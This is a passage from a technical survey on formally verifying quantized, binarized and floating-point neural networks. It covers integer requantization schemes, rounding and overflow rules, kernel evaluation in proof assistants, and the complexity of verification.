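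For networks with a single input, one can run the program on every possible value. Manino and colleagues did this to determine the right answers for some of their networks, testing all of the roughly 2.15 billion float32 numbers between −2 and 3. With two inputs, there would be more than 4 · 10^18 combinations.

The competition problems used to build the benchmark included 208 properties for which verifiers had reported counterexamples. After translation to C, at least one counterexample still worked for 206 of them. This fits the evidence from ordinary networks that rounding seldom changes a verdict.

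Error bounds and software verifiers suit different problems. Computing an error bound takes only a few sums per layer, so it's practical for large networks, but the bound fails when the margin is small. A software verifier can settle claims with no margin, such as that float32 SoftSign never decreases, though so far only in small programs.

### Networks that compute by rounding

Robust networks are usually less accurate than ordinary ones. On CIFAR10, the best provably robust networks classify less than 63 percent of images correctly, while ordinary networks exceed 99 percent. Even so, Hwang, Lee and colleagues prove in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) that float arithmetic does not limit what a provably robust network can do.

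According to the theorem, for any real function of inputs between −1 and 1, some float network returns exactly the function's values rounded to floats. For every box of inputs, interval analysis of the network also gives exactly the smallest and largest rounded values on that box. The theorem covers most common activation functions, including ReLU and sigmoid, and assumes that additions are done from left to right. So if any robust float classifier exists, a float network can make the same predictions, and interval analysis can prove that network robust.

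The theorem shows that such a network exists, but it may be far too large to build. A single input can take about 2.13 billion float32 values between −1 and 1. A network that matches an arbitrary function has to encode an output of about 32 bits for each value, so some functions need at least 8.5 gigabytes of weights. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the robust networks people train are less accurate.

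Surprisingly, the theorem also holds for networks whose activation function returns its input unchanged. Over the reals, such a network can compute only a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. In float32, rounding lets it compute step functions too. Adding 2^24 to a number x between 0 and 2^24 and then subtracting 2^24 rounds x to an even integer, so 0.9 becomes 0 and 1.1 becomes 2.

Hwang and colleagues thus treat rounding as part of the computation rather than as a disturbance to be bounded. For a network that depends on rounding in this way, the exact model is a different function, and we may learn almost nothing about the program from a theorem about the model. TorchLean's *Approximation and Floating Point References* takes the error-bound approach to the same subject. It starts from the theorem that ReLU networks can approximate functions of one real variable and adds an explicit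 allowance for float32 rounding.

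## Integer networks that a kernel can match bit for bit

We can use an error bound ε to transfer a theorem from the exact model to a float32 program only if the margin is larger than ε. If the program computes with integers instead, ε can be zero. A quantized network stores its weights and activations as low-precision integers, usually 8 bits each, and many such networks can run without floating-point operations. A proof assistant can define the same function over the integers, and its kernel then computes the same number that the program returns.

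Developers quantize networks mostly to save memory and time, especially on phones. Consistency between machines is a known side benefit, which Zhao, Liu and Li (2020) list alongside these savings in *Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Convolutional Neural Networks*.

### How an integer layer works

The common scheme comes from Google, where Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017) described it in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*. An 8-bit integer q, or code, stands for the real number

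r = S(q − Z).

The scale S is a positive real number, and the zero point Z is the code that stands for exactly 0. Each array of weights or activations has its own S and Z. Zero needs an exact code because convolutions often pad the edges of an image with zeros.

Let x, w and y label the inputs, weights and output of a neuron. Putting the formula into a dot product gives the output code

q_y = Z_y + M · Σ(q_w − Z_w)(q_x − Z_x), with M = S_w S_x / S_y.

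Only M is not an integer, and it is a constant. Jacob and colleagues found that it always lies between 0 and 1 in practice. They write it as 2^−n · M₀, with M₀ between 1/2 and 1, and store the integer nearest to 2^31 · M₀. A neuron then takes four steps:

1. Subtract the zero points, multiply each input by its weight, and add the products to a 32-bit running total.
2. Add the bias, a 32-bit integer with scale S_w S_x and zero point 0.
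3. Requantize the total, which means scaling it back to the narrow output format. The program multiplies by the stored integer, divides by 2^31 and rounds, then divides by 2^n and rounds again.
4. Add Z_y and clamp the result to the 8-bit range, replacing anything outside the range with the nearest end of it.

The clamp can also do the work of ReLU. If Z_y is the lowest code, every negative result becomes Z_y, which stands for 0.

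LiteRT, formerly TensorFlow Lite, still uses this scheme with small changes. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* restricts weights to the range −127 to 127 and sets their zero point to 0, so nothing needs to be subtracted from them. Each output channel of a convolution can have its own weight scale, and therefore its own M.

Large language models need operations other than dot products and clamps. Karim (2026), in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, describes tritify, a program that runs these models entirely with integers. It uses weights of about 19 bits instead of 8 and chooses the scale of each activation array at run time from the array's largest value. It replaces the square root in normalization layers with an integer algorithm, and the exponential and the activation function GELU with lookup tables.

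Lookup tables also suit a kernel. A function from 8-bit codes to 8-bit codes is a list of 256 numbers, which a user can copy into the proof file, whereas Lean's floating-point exponential is opaque to the kernel.

### A layer with two neurons

In this example, three inputs have scale 1/64 and zero point −128, the weights have scale 1/32 and zero point 0, and the outputs have scale 1/20 and zero point −128. The real inputs 1.5, 0.5 and 2 have the codes −32, −96 and 0. Subtracting the zero point from each code gives 96, 32 and 128.

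The first neuron has weights 1, −2 and 0.75, with codes 32, −64 and 24. Its bias is 0.1. The bias scale is 1/64 · 1/32 = 1/2,048, so the bias becomes 204.8, which rounds to 205. The total is

96 · 32 − 32 · 64 + 128 · 24 + 205 = 4,301.

The multiplier M is 20/2,048 = 5/512, or 2^−6 · 0.625, and the stored integer is 0.625 · 2^31 = 1,342,177,280. Multiplying the total by this integer and dividing by 2^31 gives 2,688.125, which rounds to 2,688. Dividing by 2^6 gives 42 exactly. The output code is 42 − 128 = −86, which stands for 42/20 = 2.1. The real-number neuron also gives 2.1.

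The second neuron has weights −1, 0.5 and 1 and bias −0.125. Its total is

−96 · 32 + 32 · 16 + 128 · 32 − 256 = 1,280.

The multiplication gives 800, and 800/64 is 12.5, a tie. Rounding ties away from zero gives 13 and the code −115, while rounding ties to even gives 12 and the code −116. The codes stand for 0.65 and 0.6, which are equally far from the real-number neuron's output of 0.625.

If a Lean user defines the layer over the integers and rounds ties away from zero, the kernel can reduce it to −86 and −115. The resulting theorem holds for a program that rounds ties the same way, but not for one that rounds ties to even.

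### Why the order of additions stops mattering

Integer addition is associative, so every evaluation order gives the same sum. If the products are 2^24, 1 and −2^24, a program using 32-bit integers gets 1 whichever two it adds first.

Overflow is the only complication. A signed 32-bit integer can be at most 2^31 − 1, and the product of two signed 8-bit integers is at most (−128) · (−128) = 2^14. The sum of 131,071 such products is at most 2^31 − 2^14, which fits, but one more product can bring the sum to 2^31 and cause an overflow.

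Subtracting zero points lowers this limit. A LiteRT input minus its zero point can be anywhere from −255 to 255, so a product can reach 255 · 127 = 32,385. The sum of up to 66,311 such products is sure to fit in 32 bits, or slightly fewer with a bias. Few neurons have that many inputs. For a particular network, a kernel can rule out overflow by checking that, for each neuron, 255 times the sum of the absolute weights, plus the absolute bias, is below 2^31.

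If a sum overflows, most processors wrap around, keeping only the lowest 32 bits. This is arithmetic modulo 2^32, which is still associative. Signed 8-bit integers, for example, run from −128 to 127, so adding 100 and 100 gives 200, which wraps to −56. Subtracting 100 then gives −156, which wraps to 100, the correct value of 100 + 100 − 100. Intermediate overflow is therefore harmless if the final sum fits. In C, however, signed overflow is undefined behaviour, so a program that relies on wrapping should use unsigned integers or a compiler setting that guarantees it.

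Saturation replaces a result that is too large with the largest value that fits, so the sum can depend on the order of the additions. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, 100 + 100 gives 127, and subtracting 100 leaves 27, whereas 100 − 100 gives 0, and adding 100 gives 100. Clamping only once, after the complete sum, avoids this order dependence, which float32 addition also has.

Some processors saturate between additions. Intel's VPMADDUBSW instruction multiplies unsigned by signed 8-bit integers and adds neighbouring pairs of products, saturating each sum to a signed 16-bit integer. For two products of 255 · 127, it returns 32,767 instead of 64,770.

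Jacob and colleagues also add pairs of products in 16 bits on ARM processors, but they avoid overflow by never using −128 as a weight. The sum of two products is then at most 2 · 127 · 128 = 32,512. If both factors in each product could be −128, the sum could be 32,768, one more than a signed 16-bit integer can hold.

Without saturation, the number of threads, the width of the processor's instructions and the timing of a GPU no longer affect the sum. Karim ran a language model with half a billion parameters on an Apple ARM processor and an AMD x86 processor. On an input of 512 tokens, the outputs had the same SHA-256 hash, which would almost certainly differ if even one bit of the output did. Using more threads and wider instructions cut the time from 133.7 to 11.4 seconds and left the hash unchanged. A model with 107 billion parameters produced the same hash when split across three machines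 as it did on one.

Bit-for-bit agreement requires equality for every allowed input, but a matching hash covers only the tested input. The tests are still good evidence, because the algebra behind them doesn't depend on the input.

Verifiers can also reorder the sums in a quantized network to make them easier for an automated solver, as in earlier work cited by Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*. Henzinger and colleagues show that proving a property of a quantized network for all inputs is still PSPACE-hard.

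Let K be the network defined in a proof assistant with integers of any size, and let D be the program. If no sum overflows and K and D otherwise follow the same rules, then K(q) = D(q) for every list q of input codes. The rounding premise holds with ε = 0, so a theorem about K applies to D without requiring a margin. An attacker can still look for inputs with a small margin, but two different integer scores differ by at least 1, and K and D have no rounding difference that could change their order.

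### What has to match

A program without floats can still differ from its definition in a proof assistant. Karim points out that avoiding floating point is neither necessary nor sufficient for identical results, because the widths of the integers, overflow, rounding and shifts all need fixed rules. For bit-for-bit agreement, a user has to specify:

- every integer weight, bias and zero point, and the multiplier and shift for each scale change
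- the width of the running total, and whether it wraps or saturates
- the rounding rule, including ties, and how many times the program rounds
- the places where the program requantizes, and the limits of each clamp
- the conversion of the original input to integers
- the comparison that turns the final scores into an answer.

Rounding causes the most trouble. Dividing by 2^3 = 8 can give these results:

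| Rule | −12/8 = −1.5 | 12/8 = 1.5 | 20/8 = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest, ties away from zero | −2 | 2 | 3 |
| Nearest, ties to even | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Nearest, ties up | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Always down | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| Always towards zero | −1 | 1 | 2 |

Jacob and colleagues wanted to round ties away from zero, but ARM's rounding shift instruction rounds them up, so −12/8 became −1 instead of −2. Ties are common in integer arithmetic. When a program divides by 2^6, about one total in 64 is a tie. Rounding them all up biased the outputs upward, which noticeably reduced the accuracy of whole networks. Google's library now corrects the instruction's result.

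NVIDIA's TensorRT software uses yet another rule. It rounds ties to even when converting to 8-bit integers, according to *Quantization Schemes* in its documentation. The second neuron in the example would then return −116 instead of −115.

Programs can also round ties the same way but round a different number of times. Jacob and colleagues round once after the multiplication and again after the shift, while Karim keeps the whole product in 128 bits and rounds once. With M = 5/512, the exact result for a total of 563 is about 5.498, which rounds to 5. With two roundings, 563 · 0.625 = 351.875 rounds to 352, and then 352/64 = 5.5 rounds to 6.

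In Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, the standard integer division of −12 by 8 gives −2, while in C it gives −1. A formula copied from a C program can therefore return a different number when the total is negative.

The multiplier can also vary with the hardware. Jacob and colleagues allow M₀ to be a 16-bit or a 32-bit integer, and the two can round a total differently. A user should therefore copy the program's multiplier rather than recompute it from the scales.

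Software may also requantize at different points. Jacob and colleagues combine the dot product, bias and activation into one operation and requantize once at the end. A program that returns to 8 bits between these steps can get a different result. Layers that add two arrays need an extra requantization if the arrays have different scales. Average pooling, which replaces a block of pixels with their mean, requires division, so it needs its own rounding rule.

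Google's specification for LiteRT gives the ranges, zero points and scale restrictions for each operation, but not the rounding rule for requantization. Google accepts that hardware makers may deviate slightly from the specification, so implementations may not match bit for bit, and it provides tests with a tolerance for each operation. A theorem about "the LiteRT model" therefore needs to name the implementation.

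When two integer programs give different results, the difference is larger than an ordinary float32 rounding error. One unit in an 8-bit output is 1/255 of its range, about 66,000 times float32's unit roundoff. If the next layer has a weight of 127 and the same M as in the example, a one-unit difference changes its result by 127 · 5/512, or about 1.2 units, before rounding.

Image inputs are simple to convert. Pixels are already integers from 0 to 255, so subtracting 128 gives the code without rounding. For a float input x, the program has to compute x/S and round it, so small differences in the arithmetic can again change the code. Suppose S is 41/4,096, about 0.01, and x is exactly half of S. Float32 division gives 0.5, which rounds away from zero to 1. A program that saves time by multiplying by a stored float32 value of 1/S gets about 0.49999997, which rounds to 0.

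At the network's output, 8-bit scores often tie because they can take only 256 values. With M = 5/512, totals of 4,300 and 4,301 both round to 42. A program that picks the first of the tied highest scores then gives a different label from one that picks the last, and a robustness property that requires a strictly higher score fails for both programs. If the classes share a scale, comparing the 32-bit totals instead avoids this tie.

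### Binarized networks

A binarized network takes quantization to its limit, with one bit for each neuron's output. As Yang, Tan and colleagues define it in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, the inputs x_i are 0 or 1, the weights w_i are −1 or 1, and the neuron returns 1 exactly when

w_1x_1 + … + w_nx_n + b ≥ 0.

The result is already a single bit, so it needs no multiplier or shift, and there are no ties to round. The bias b may be a real number, but the rest of the sum is an integer, so rounding b down to an integer doesn't change any answer.

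Such a neuron just counts. Write ¬x for 1 − x, so that −x equals ¬x − 1. For weights 1, −1 and 1 and bias −1, the condition x_1 − x_2 + x_3 − 1 ≥ 0 becomes

x_1 + ¬x_2 + x_3 ≥ 2,

meaning that at least two of the three statements "x_1 is 1", "x_2 is 0" and "x_3 is 1" are true. A whole network becomes a set of such conditions, and a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values satisfying a logical formula, can search them for a counterexample.

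Jia and Rinard built a verifier on this idea in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020), partly because floating-point errors undermine verifiers for real-valued networks. Their solver handles the counting conditions directly instead of translating each one into many simple clauses. According to Yang, Tan and colleagues, this let the solver scale to networks with thousands of neurons, but it can't produce a proof when it finds no counterexample.

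Yang, Tan and colleagues extended another solver to produce such proofs and built a checker for them. They verified the checker down to its machine code with CakeML, a programming language with a proved compiler. Of 960 robustness problems, 125 have no counterexample. The solver settled all 125, and the checker confirmed 124 of the proofs, with a time limit of 500 seconds. An approach that translates everything into ordinary clauses succeeded on 77. The proofs also exposed a bug in the new solver that would have been hard to find by ordinary testing.

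Here robustness means that changing up to a given number of input bits does not change the output. The checker's answer applies to the deployed network without any allowance for rounding, provided that the formula describes the network correctly and the program implements it.

The main drawback of these networks is that they are uncommon in practice, as Henzinger and colleagues note. Networks with several bits per value are much harder to turn into formulas of this kind.

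### Rounding float results back to a grid

Jia and Rinard also suggested a way to get exact results from floating-point hardware. Suppose every activation is a multiple of s₀, every weight is a multiple of s₁, and the bias is a multiple of g = s₀s₁. Each product is then a multiple of g, and so is the exact sum. If the computed sum is off by at most E, and g > 2E, rounding it to the nearest multiple of g gives the exact sum, whatever the evaluation order.

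For an ordinary float32 dot product, a grid this coarse makes the last rounding unnecessary. Let s₀ and s₁ be powers of two, and let A be the sum of the products' absolute values. If A ≤ 2^24 · g, float32 can represent every partial sum exactly, so no addition rounds. With the bound E = γ_n A, the condition g > 2E implies A < 2^23 · g/n, which is well below that limit.

The same reasoning shows that a float32 program can run many integer layers exactly. A sum of 1,024 products of signed 8-bit integers has magnitude at most 1,024 · 2^14 = 2^24, and float32 contains every whole number up to that size. The sum for a neuron with 784 such products is therefore exact in any order of addition, even on hardware with no integer instructions.

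Rounding back to the grid is more useful for algorithms whose intermediate values fall off the grid. Some programs compute convolutions with a Fourier transform, which multiplies by sines and cosines that are mostly irrational, so the result has an error even if all inputs and weights are whole numbers. Larger versions of the Winograd algorithm multiply by fractions such as 1/6, which float32 also can't represent exactly. In these cases, a very loose bound E is enough if the grid is coarse enough.

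The corrected sum is a multiple of s₀s₁, but the next layer needs multiples of s₀, so the program has to round again. Like any requantization, this rounding needs a fixed rule for ties. With that rule, every environment gets the same result, because the program starts from the exact sum. Jia and Rinard proposed the method as a possible remedy but reported no experiment with it.

### Integer networks inside proof assistants

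As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a run of a quantized or binarized network by kernel evaluation or its equivalent in Rocq, Lean, Isabelle, HOL4 or ACL2, so there is no network size or running time to report.

Several projects come close to running an integer network inside a proof assistant's kernel. The checker by Yang, Tan and colleagues has a machine-checked correctness proof, but it runs as compiled code outside any kernel. Rocq users have imported a TensorFlow network with 784 inputs, ten hidden neurons and 2-bit weights, but they ran it as ordinary compiled code, which first converts the weights to a higher-precision format. TorchLean has a fixed-point format, but George and colleagues do not report running an integer network in the kernel.

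LeanCert may be the most promising starting point. This Lean library has a type for layers whose weights all share one power-of-two scale, so that the layer needs only integer arithmetic. No one appears to have published how long Lean's kernel takes to evaluate such a layer.

The kernel should run an integer network much faster than a float32 network of the same size. In a float32 network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, the kernel has to round almost every one of roughly 159,000 products and sums. In an integer network of that size, it requantizes only 110 times, once per neuron. Lean's kernel also has built-in arithmetic for natural numbers of any size, so it doesn't have to unfold the definition of multiplication. It would probably spend most of its time stepping through the lists of weights.

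## What quantization changes and what it leaves in floating point

A theorem about an integer network can hold for the running program with no allowance for rounding, but it doesn't cover the float32 network as originally trained. Quantization rounds the weights and the output of every layer, so the quantized network is a different function, and any property proved for the original needs a new proof.

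Many deployed models are also only partly integer. Wherever they still use floats, the result can again depend on the order of operations.

### Robustness can come and go with the number of bits

One might expect a quantized network to approach the exact model steadily as the number of bits grows. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, give a small counterexample. Three neurons in a row compute h₁ = x/2, then h₂ = 1 − h₁, then y = 1.5 · h₂. The network uses fixed-point numbers and drops any extra bits after each multiplication. One fractional bit is enough to store all the weights and biases exactly, so only the intermediate results change. For x = 1.5 they are:

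| Fractional bits | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Exact model | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

The property y > 0.3 holds with one fractional bit, fails with two and holds again with three. Giacobbe and colleagues turn this into a classifier by adding a second output that competes with y. The classifier is robust around x = 1.5 with one or three fractional bits but not with two.

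They then looked for the same effect in an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. They compared the exact model with versions of 6 to 10 bits on 244 images, allowing each pixel to change by one or two brightness levels:

| Bits | Only the exact model is robust | Only the quantized network is robust |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 2.9% | 0.4% |
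| 9 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Here 0.4 percent is a single image. Most of the 25 percent at 6 bits probably comes from ordinary mistakes, since the 6-bit network classified only 73.4 percent of the unchanged images correctly, compared with 94.7 percent for the float network. But some images were robust at 7 bits and vulnerable at 9 and 10. At 10 bits, a fifth of the attacks computed for the exact model failed on the quantized network, though other attacks on the same images worked.

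Ordinary testing can miss such changes. Giacobbe and colleagues also trained a network to predict students' maths scores and computed how far its prediction could change if only the student's gender did. The limit was 15 points at 10 bits and 22 points at 6 bits, while the average test error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points.

*Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) reports similarly erratic results for small networks trained on the Iris and Vocalic datasets. The paper suggests this happened because the affected properties were already close to failing, so any small change in the implementation could make them fail.

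### Bounding the difference from the original

As with float32 rounding, a proof about the exact model can still carry over to the quantized network if its margin is large enough to cover the difference between the two networks' scores. This requires a bound on that difference, and the difference is usually much larger than a float32 rounding error.

*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) computes such bounds with zonotopes. A zonotope describes each value as a centre plus a weighted sum of unknowns between −1 and 1. It preserves the dependence between values that share an unknown, which ordinary intervals lose. Rounding to the nearest integer adds a new unknown with weight 1/2. When a value might also fall outside the range of its format, the method encloses the combined effect of rounding and clamping between two parallel lines.

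They tested this on ten aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. When each input could change by up to 3/256, a version with extra constraints bounded the quantization error by intervals with an average width of 1.4. The symbolic mode of QEBVerif, an earlier tool, gave 8.5. For changes of up to 26/256, QEBVerif did better, with an average width of 435.0 compared with 705.6.

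The intervals are very wide mostly because the analysis is loose. For changes of up to 19/256, going from 6 to 10 bits altered the zonotope bounds by less than 0.3 percent, although the actual quantization error should shrink a lot. These bounds also cover only the difference from the exact model, so a comparison with the float32 program has to add that program's own rounding error.

*Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025) presents CoMPAQt, a method that corrects a quantized network while it runs. CoMPAQt first computes an upper bound on the quantized network's confidence when its label differs from the original network's. If the quantized network's confidence on a new input exceeds this bound, the labels must match. Otherwise, the system tries a version with more bits. CoMPAQt gave the original label for every input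 and used, on average, 3.8 times less computation than the original network. Standard quantization used even less computation, but in a collision-avoidance test an 8-bit network produced flight paths more than 13 miles from the original's.

However, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen call the original a floating-point network but define it over the real numbers, so the guarantee only covers agreement with the exact model. If rounding causes the float32 program to give an input a different label from the exact model's, the corrected system could disagree with the program.

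### Fixed point with a proved error bound

Another approach is to choose the number of bits so that the error stays within a given limit. This suits controllers, whose safety proofs often use exact arithmetic but tolerate a small error in the output. *Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks* (Lohar, Jeangoudoux and colleagues, 2023) presents Aster, a tool that takes a network, the ranges of its inputs and an error limit ε, and returns a fixed-point program whose output is always within ε of the exact model's.

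Aster works in three steps:

1. Interval arithmetic gives the range of every value, and so the number of integer bits that each one needs.
2. A MILP solver chooses the number of fractional bits. Cutting a number off after π fractional bits causes an error of at most 2^−π, and the constraints add up these errors through all the layers, assuming the worst case each time.
3. Each dot product gets some extra bits for its intermediate sums. For n products, Aster adds ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 bits.

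With 500 products, for example, there are ten extra bits. Truncating each product then causes an error of at most 1/1,024 of a unit in the result's last place, so the 500 errors add up to less than half a unit.

For a car controller with 500 hidden neurons and an error limit of 0.001, Aster assigned 18 to 34 bits to different parts of the network. This took less than 50 seconds, while Daisy, an existing tool for general programs, needed more than 2.7 hours. Lohar and colleagues tested 18 controllers with up to 44,545 parameters. Aster found a solution for 15 of them at this error limit and failed on the other three because some intermediate ranges reached about 10^9.

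The resulting program uses only integers, so a kernel could reproduce its output bit for bit. The error bound also guarantees that this output is within ε of the exact model's, so an existing safety proof doesn't have to be redone if it allows for an error of ε.

Aster's correctness proof is a sketch on paper, and its solver uses limited precision. Lohar and colleagues chose SCIP, with a tolerance of 10^−15, because the tolerances of Gurobi and CPLEX, about 10^−6, were too coarse for such small errors. A check in a proof assistant wouldn't have to rely on the solver, because checking a finished choice of bits only requires recomputing the ranges and adding up the errors, which exact arithmetic can do.

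### Is it harder to verify a quantized network?

Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the input size, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and is widely believed to be larger. Verifying linear properties of exact ReLU networks is NP-complete, so the result seemed to mean that quantization makes verification harder.

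The proof starts from logical formulas with alternating quantifiers, such as "for every a there is a b such that…". If "for every" applies to k variables, there are 2^k combinations of their values. The proof builds a network whose numbers have 2^k bits, one for each combination, so with k = 40 each number would have about a trillion bits. Bitwise operations such as AND and OR then test the formula for all the combinations at once. The problem statement stays short because writing the width 2^k takes only k + 1 binary digits.

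*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that verifying a quantised network is harder than NP-complete only when the property uses bitwise operations and the bit width is given separately as a short binary number. If the weights are already in their low-precision format, finding a counterexample is NP-complete for both linear and bitwise properties. It is in NP because one can guess an input, run the network on it and check the output in polynomial time. With linear properties, the problem stays NP-complete even if the width is given separately. Checking the robustness of an 8-bit network is therefore in the same complexity class as checking the exact model.

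In practice, verifying quantized networks has been slower than verifying exact-arithmetic models. Linear programming handles the two straight pieces of an exact ReLU well, but an 8-bit ReLU is a step function with up to 256 levels.

Giacobbe and colleagues translated their MNIST classifier into a formula about fixed-width integers and gave it to the solver Boolector. When the formula added the products from left to right, the 6-bit network took a median of 3 hours 25 minutes per image, and all the networks with more bits timed out after 16 hours. When it added them in a balanced tree, the 6-bit median fell to 18 minutes, and the 10-bit network took almost nine hours.

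Henzinger and colleagues improved the formula in three ways. They first compute an interval for every neuron, and remove the clamp wherever the interval shows that it can't take effect. They give each variable only as many bits as its interval requires. They also reuse multiplications, so that 6x becomes 3x shifted by one bit. For a 6-bit network of the same size, the number of images solved rose sharply:

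| Largest change per pixel | Images | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 92 | 99 |
| 2 | 99 | 20 | 94 |
| 3 | 96 | 2 | 71 |
| 4 | 97 | 1 | 54 |

Both columns report results from the same underlying SAT solver. Excluding images that timed out, the median time fell from 2,798 seconds to 5. Nearly all of the gain came from simplifying the clamps. Without that step, the method solved 88 images instead of 318, while leaving out either of the other two steps reduced the total by at most three images.

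Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, switched to integer linear programming and modelled PyTorch's quantization scheme. Their method first searches for a counterexample and computes bounds, and calls the exact solver only if neither settles the question. It handled networks more than twice as large as earlier methods could.

These networks are still small. Debbas and colleagues used networks with 300 hidden neurons in 2026, whereas verifiers for exact models have proved robustness for networks with more than a million neurons. Exact verification of float32 code is no more advanced, judging by the tests that Manino and colleagues ran.

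Sampling scales better but gives a weaker guarantee. *ProCerDCL* (2026) treats a compiled network as a black box and certifies, with high probability, that random changes to an input rarely alter the label. It gave a conclusive answer for 199 of 200 inputs on two real 8-bit TensorRT engines. A deliberate attack still succeeded for 55.3 and 65.3 percent of inputs on the same engines, because the certificate doesn't rule out rare changes that alter the label.

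### Language models that are only partly integer

Most quantized language models mix integers and floats, and whether bit-for-bit agreement survives depends on where the floats are.

**Weight-only quantization** stores the weights as small integers, often of 4 bits, to save memory. The program converts them back to floats before multiplying them by the activations, which are always floats. Suppose three weights have codes 1, 1 and −1 with a scale of 1, and the activations are 2^24, 1 and 2^24. The products are 2^24, 1 and −2^24, and their float32 sum is again 0 or 1 depending on the order of addition. Agreement with the exact-arithmetic model is therefore no easier to reach than for an ordinary float network. The only gain is that the weights take less space in the proof file.

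Floating-point scale factors are less of a problem. Many programs add up integer products exactly and then multiply the total by a float. IEEE 754 defines a single correct result for that multiplication, so the program and its definition in the proof assistant still agree if both use the same float operations in the same places.

A model that treats the scale as an exact number can produce a different integer from a float32 program. Suppose the scale is the float32 number nearest to 0.1, which is 13,421,773 · 2^−27, and the integer total is 5. The exact product is 0.5 + 2^−27, which rounds to 1. In float32 the product is 0.5, which rounds to 0 if ties go to even. Huang and colleagues use exact real scales in their model, so their verifier would get 1 here instead of 0.

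Agreement becomes harder again if each group of 32 or 128 weights has its own scale, as in many formats for language models. The sum within a group can be exact, but the program then adds the scaled group totals as floats, so the result can depend on the order of addition. Biases can also make agreement harder. In the scheme that Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen describe, the biases and sums stay in floating point.

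Softmax and normalization usually stay in floating point even when the large matrix multiplications use integers. Softmax needs exponentials, which different libraries round differently, and a sum over all of them. Normalization divides a list of activations by a measure of their typical size, which requires another long sum and a square root. The proof assistant's definition agrees with the program only if it copies the program's exact method for each function and its order of additions. A difference in the last bit can also grow, because the next integer layer rounds these values to codes, and a small difference can change which code a value near a tie rounds to.

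Small float formats are now common in large language models. One 8-bit format, with 4 exponent bits and 3 fraction bits, has a largest value of 448 and a smallest positive value of 2^−9. Every product of two such numbers fits exactly in float32, but a sum of products may not. Adding 448 · 448, then 2^−9 · 2^−9, then −448 · 448 gives 0 in float32. Adding the two large products first gives the exact sum, 2^−18. Whether the computed sum matches the exact one depends on the order of the additions and on how the hardware keeps its running total.

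The positive values in the usual 4-bit floating-point format are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so every product is a multiple of 0.25 with magnitude at most 36. In MXFP4, blocks of 32 numbers share a scale that is a power of two. Before scaling, the products from one pair of blocks add up to at most 1,152 in magnitude. Float32 can represent every partial sum exactly, so adding the products within a block in any order gives the same bits. Rounding can still occur when the program adds totals from blocks with very different scales.

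A proof assistant can define formats this small completely, as Chang and colleagues did for P3109, but it also needs a definition of the sum that the hardware computes.

### Transformers that use only integers

A transformer can compute softmax and normalization without floats. Karim's program does this, and so does I-BERT (Kim, Gholami and colleagues, 2021), which uses polynomials instead of lookup tables.

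To compute e^x for softmax, I-BERT first subtracts the largest score from all the others, so that x is never positive. It then writes x as p − z ln 2, where z is a whole number and p lies between −ln 2 and 0. This gives e^x = 2^−z · e^p. The factor 2^−z is a bit shift, and for e^p I-BERT uses

0.3585(p + 1.353)² + 0.344,

which is within about 0.002 of the true value. With fixed scales, all of this takes only integer additions, multiplications and shifts. A kernel can evaluate it, and the result doesn't depend on a library's exponential.

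Quantization can cause very little loss of accuracy. After some further training, I-BERT matched or slightly exceeded the two full-precision versions of the language model RoBERTa it was based on, on a standard set of language-understanding tests. But average accuracy doesn't show that a quantized model and its original agree on any particular input.

Large models that generate text are harder to quantize because a few of their activations are much bigger than the rest. A single 8-bit scale that covers the largest activations leaves few codes for the others. Karim's program runs such models with integers only, but its 19-bit weights take more than twice the space of 8-bit weights.
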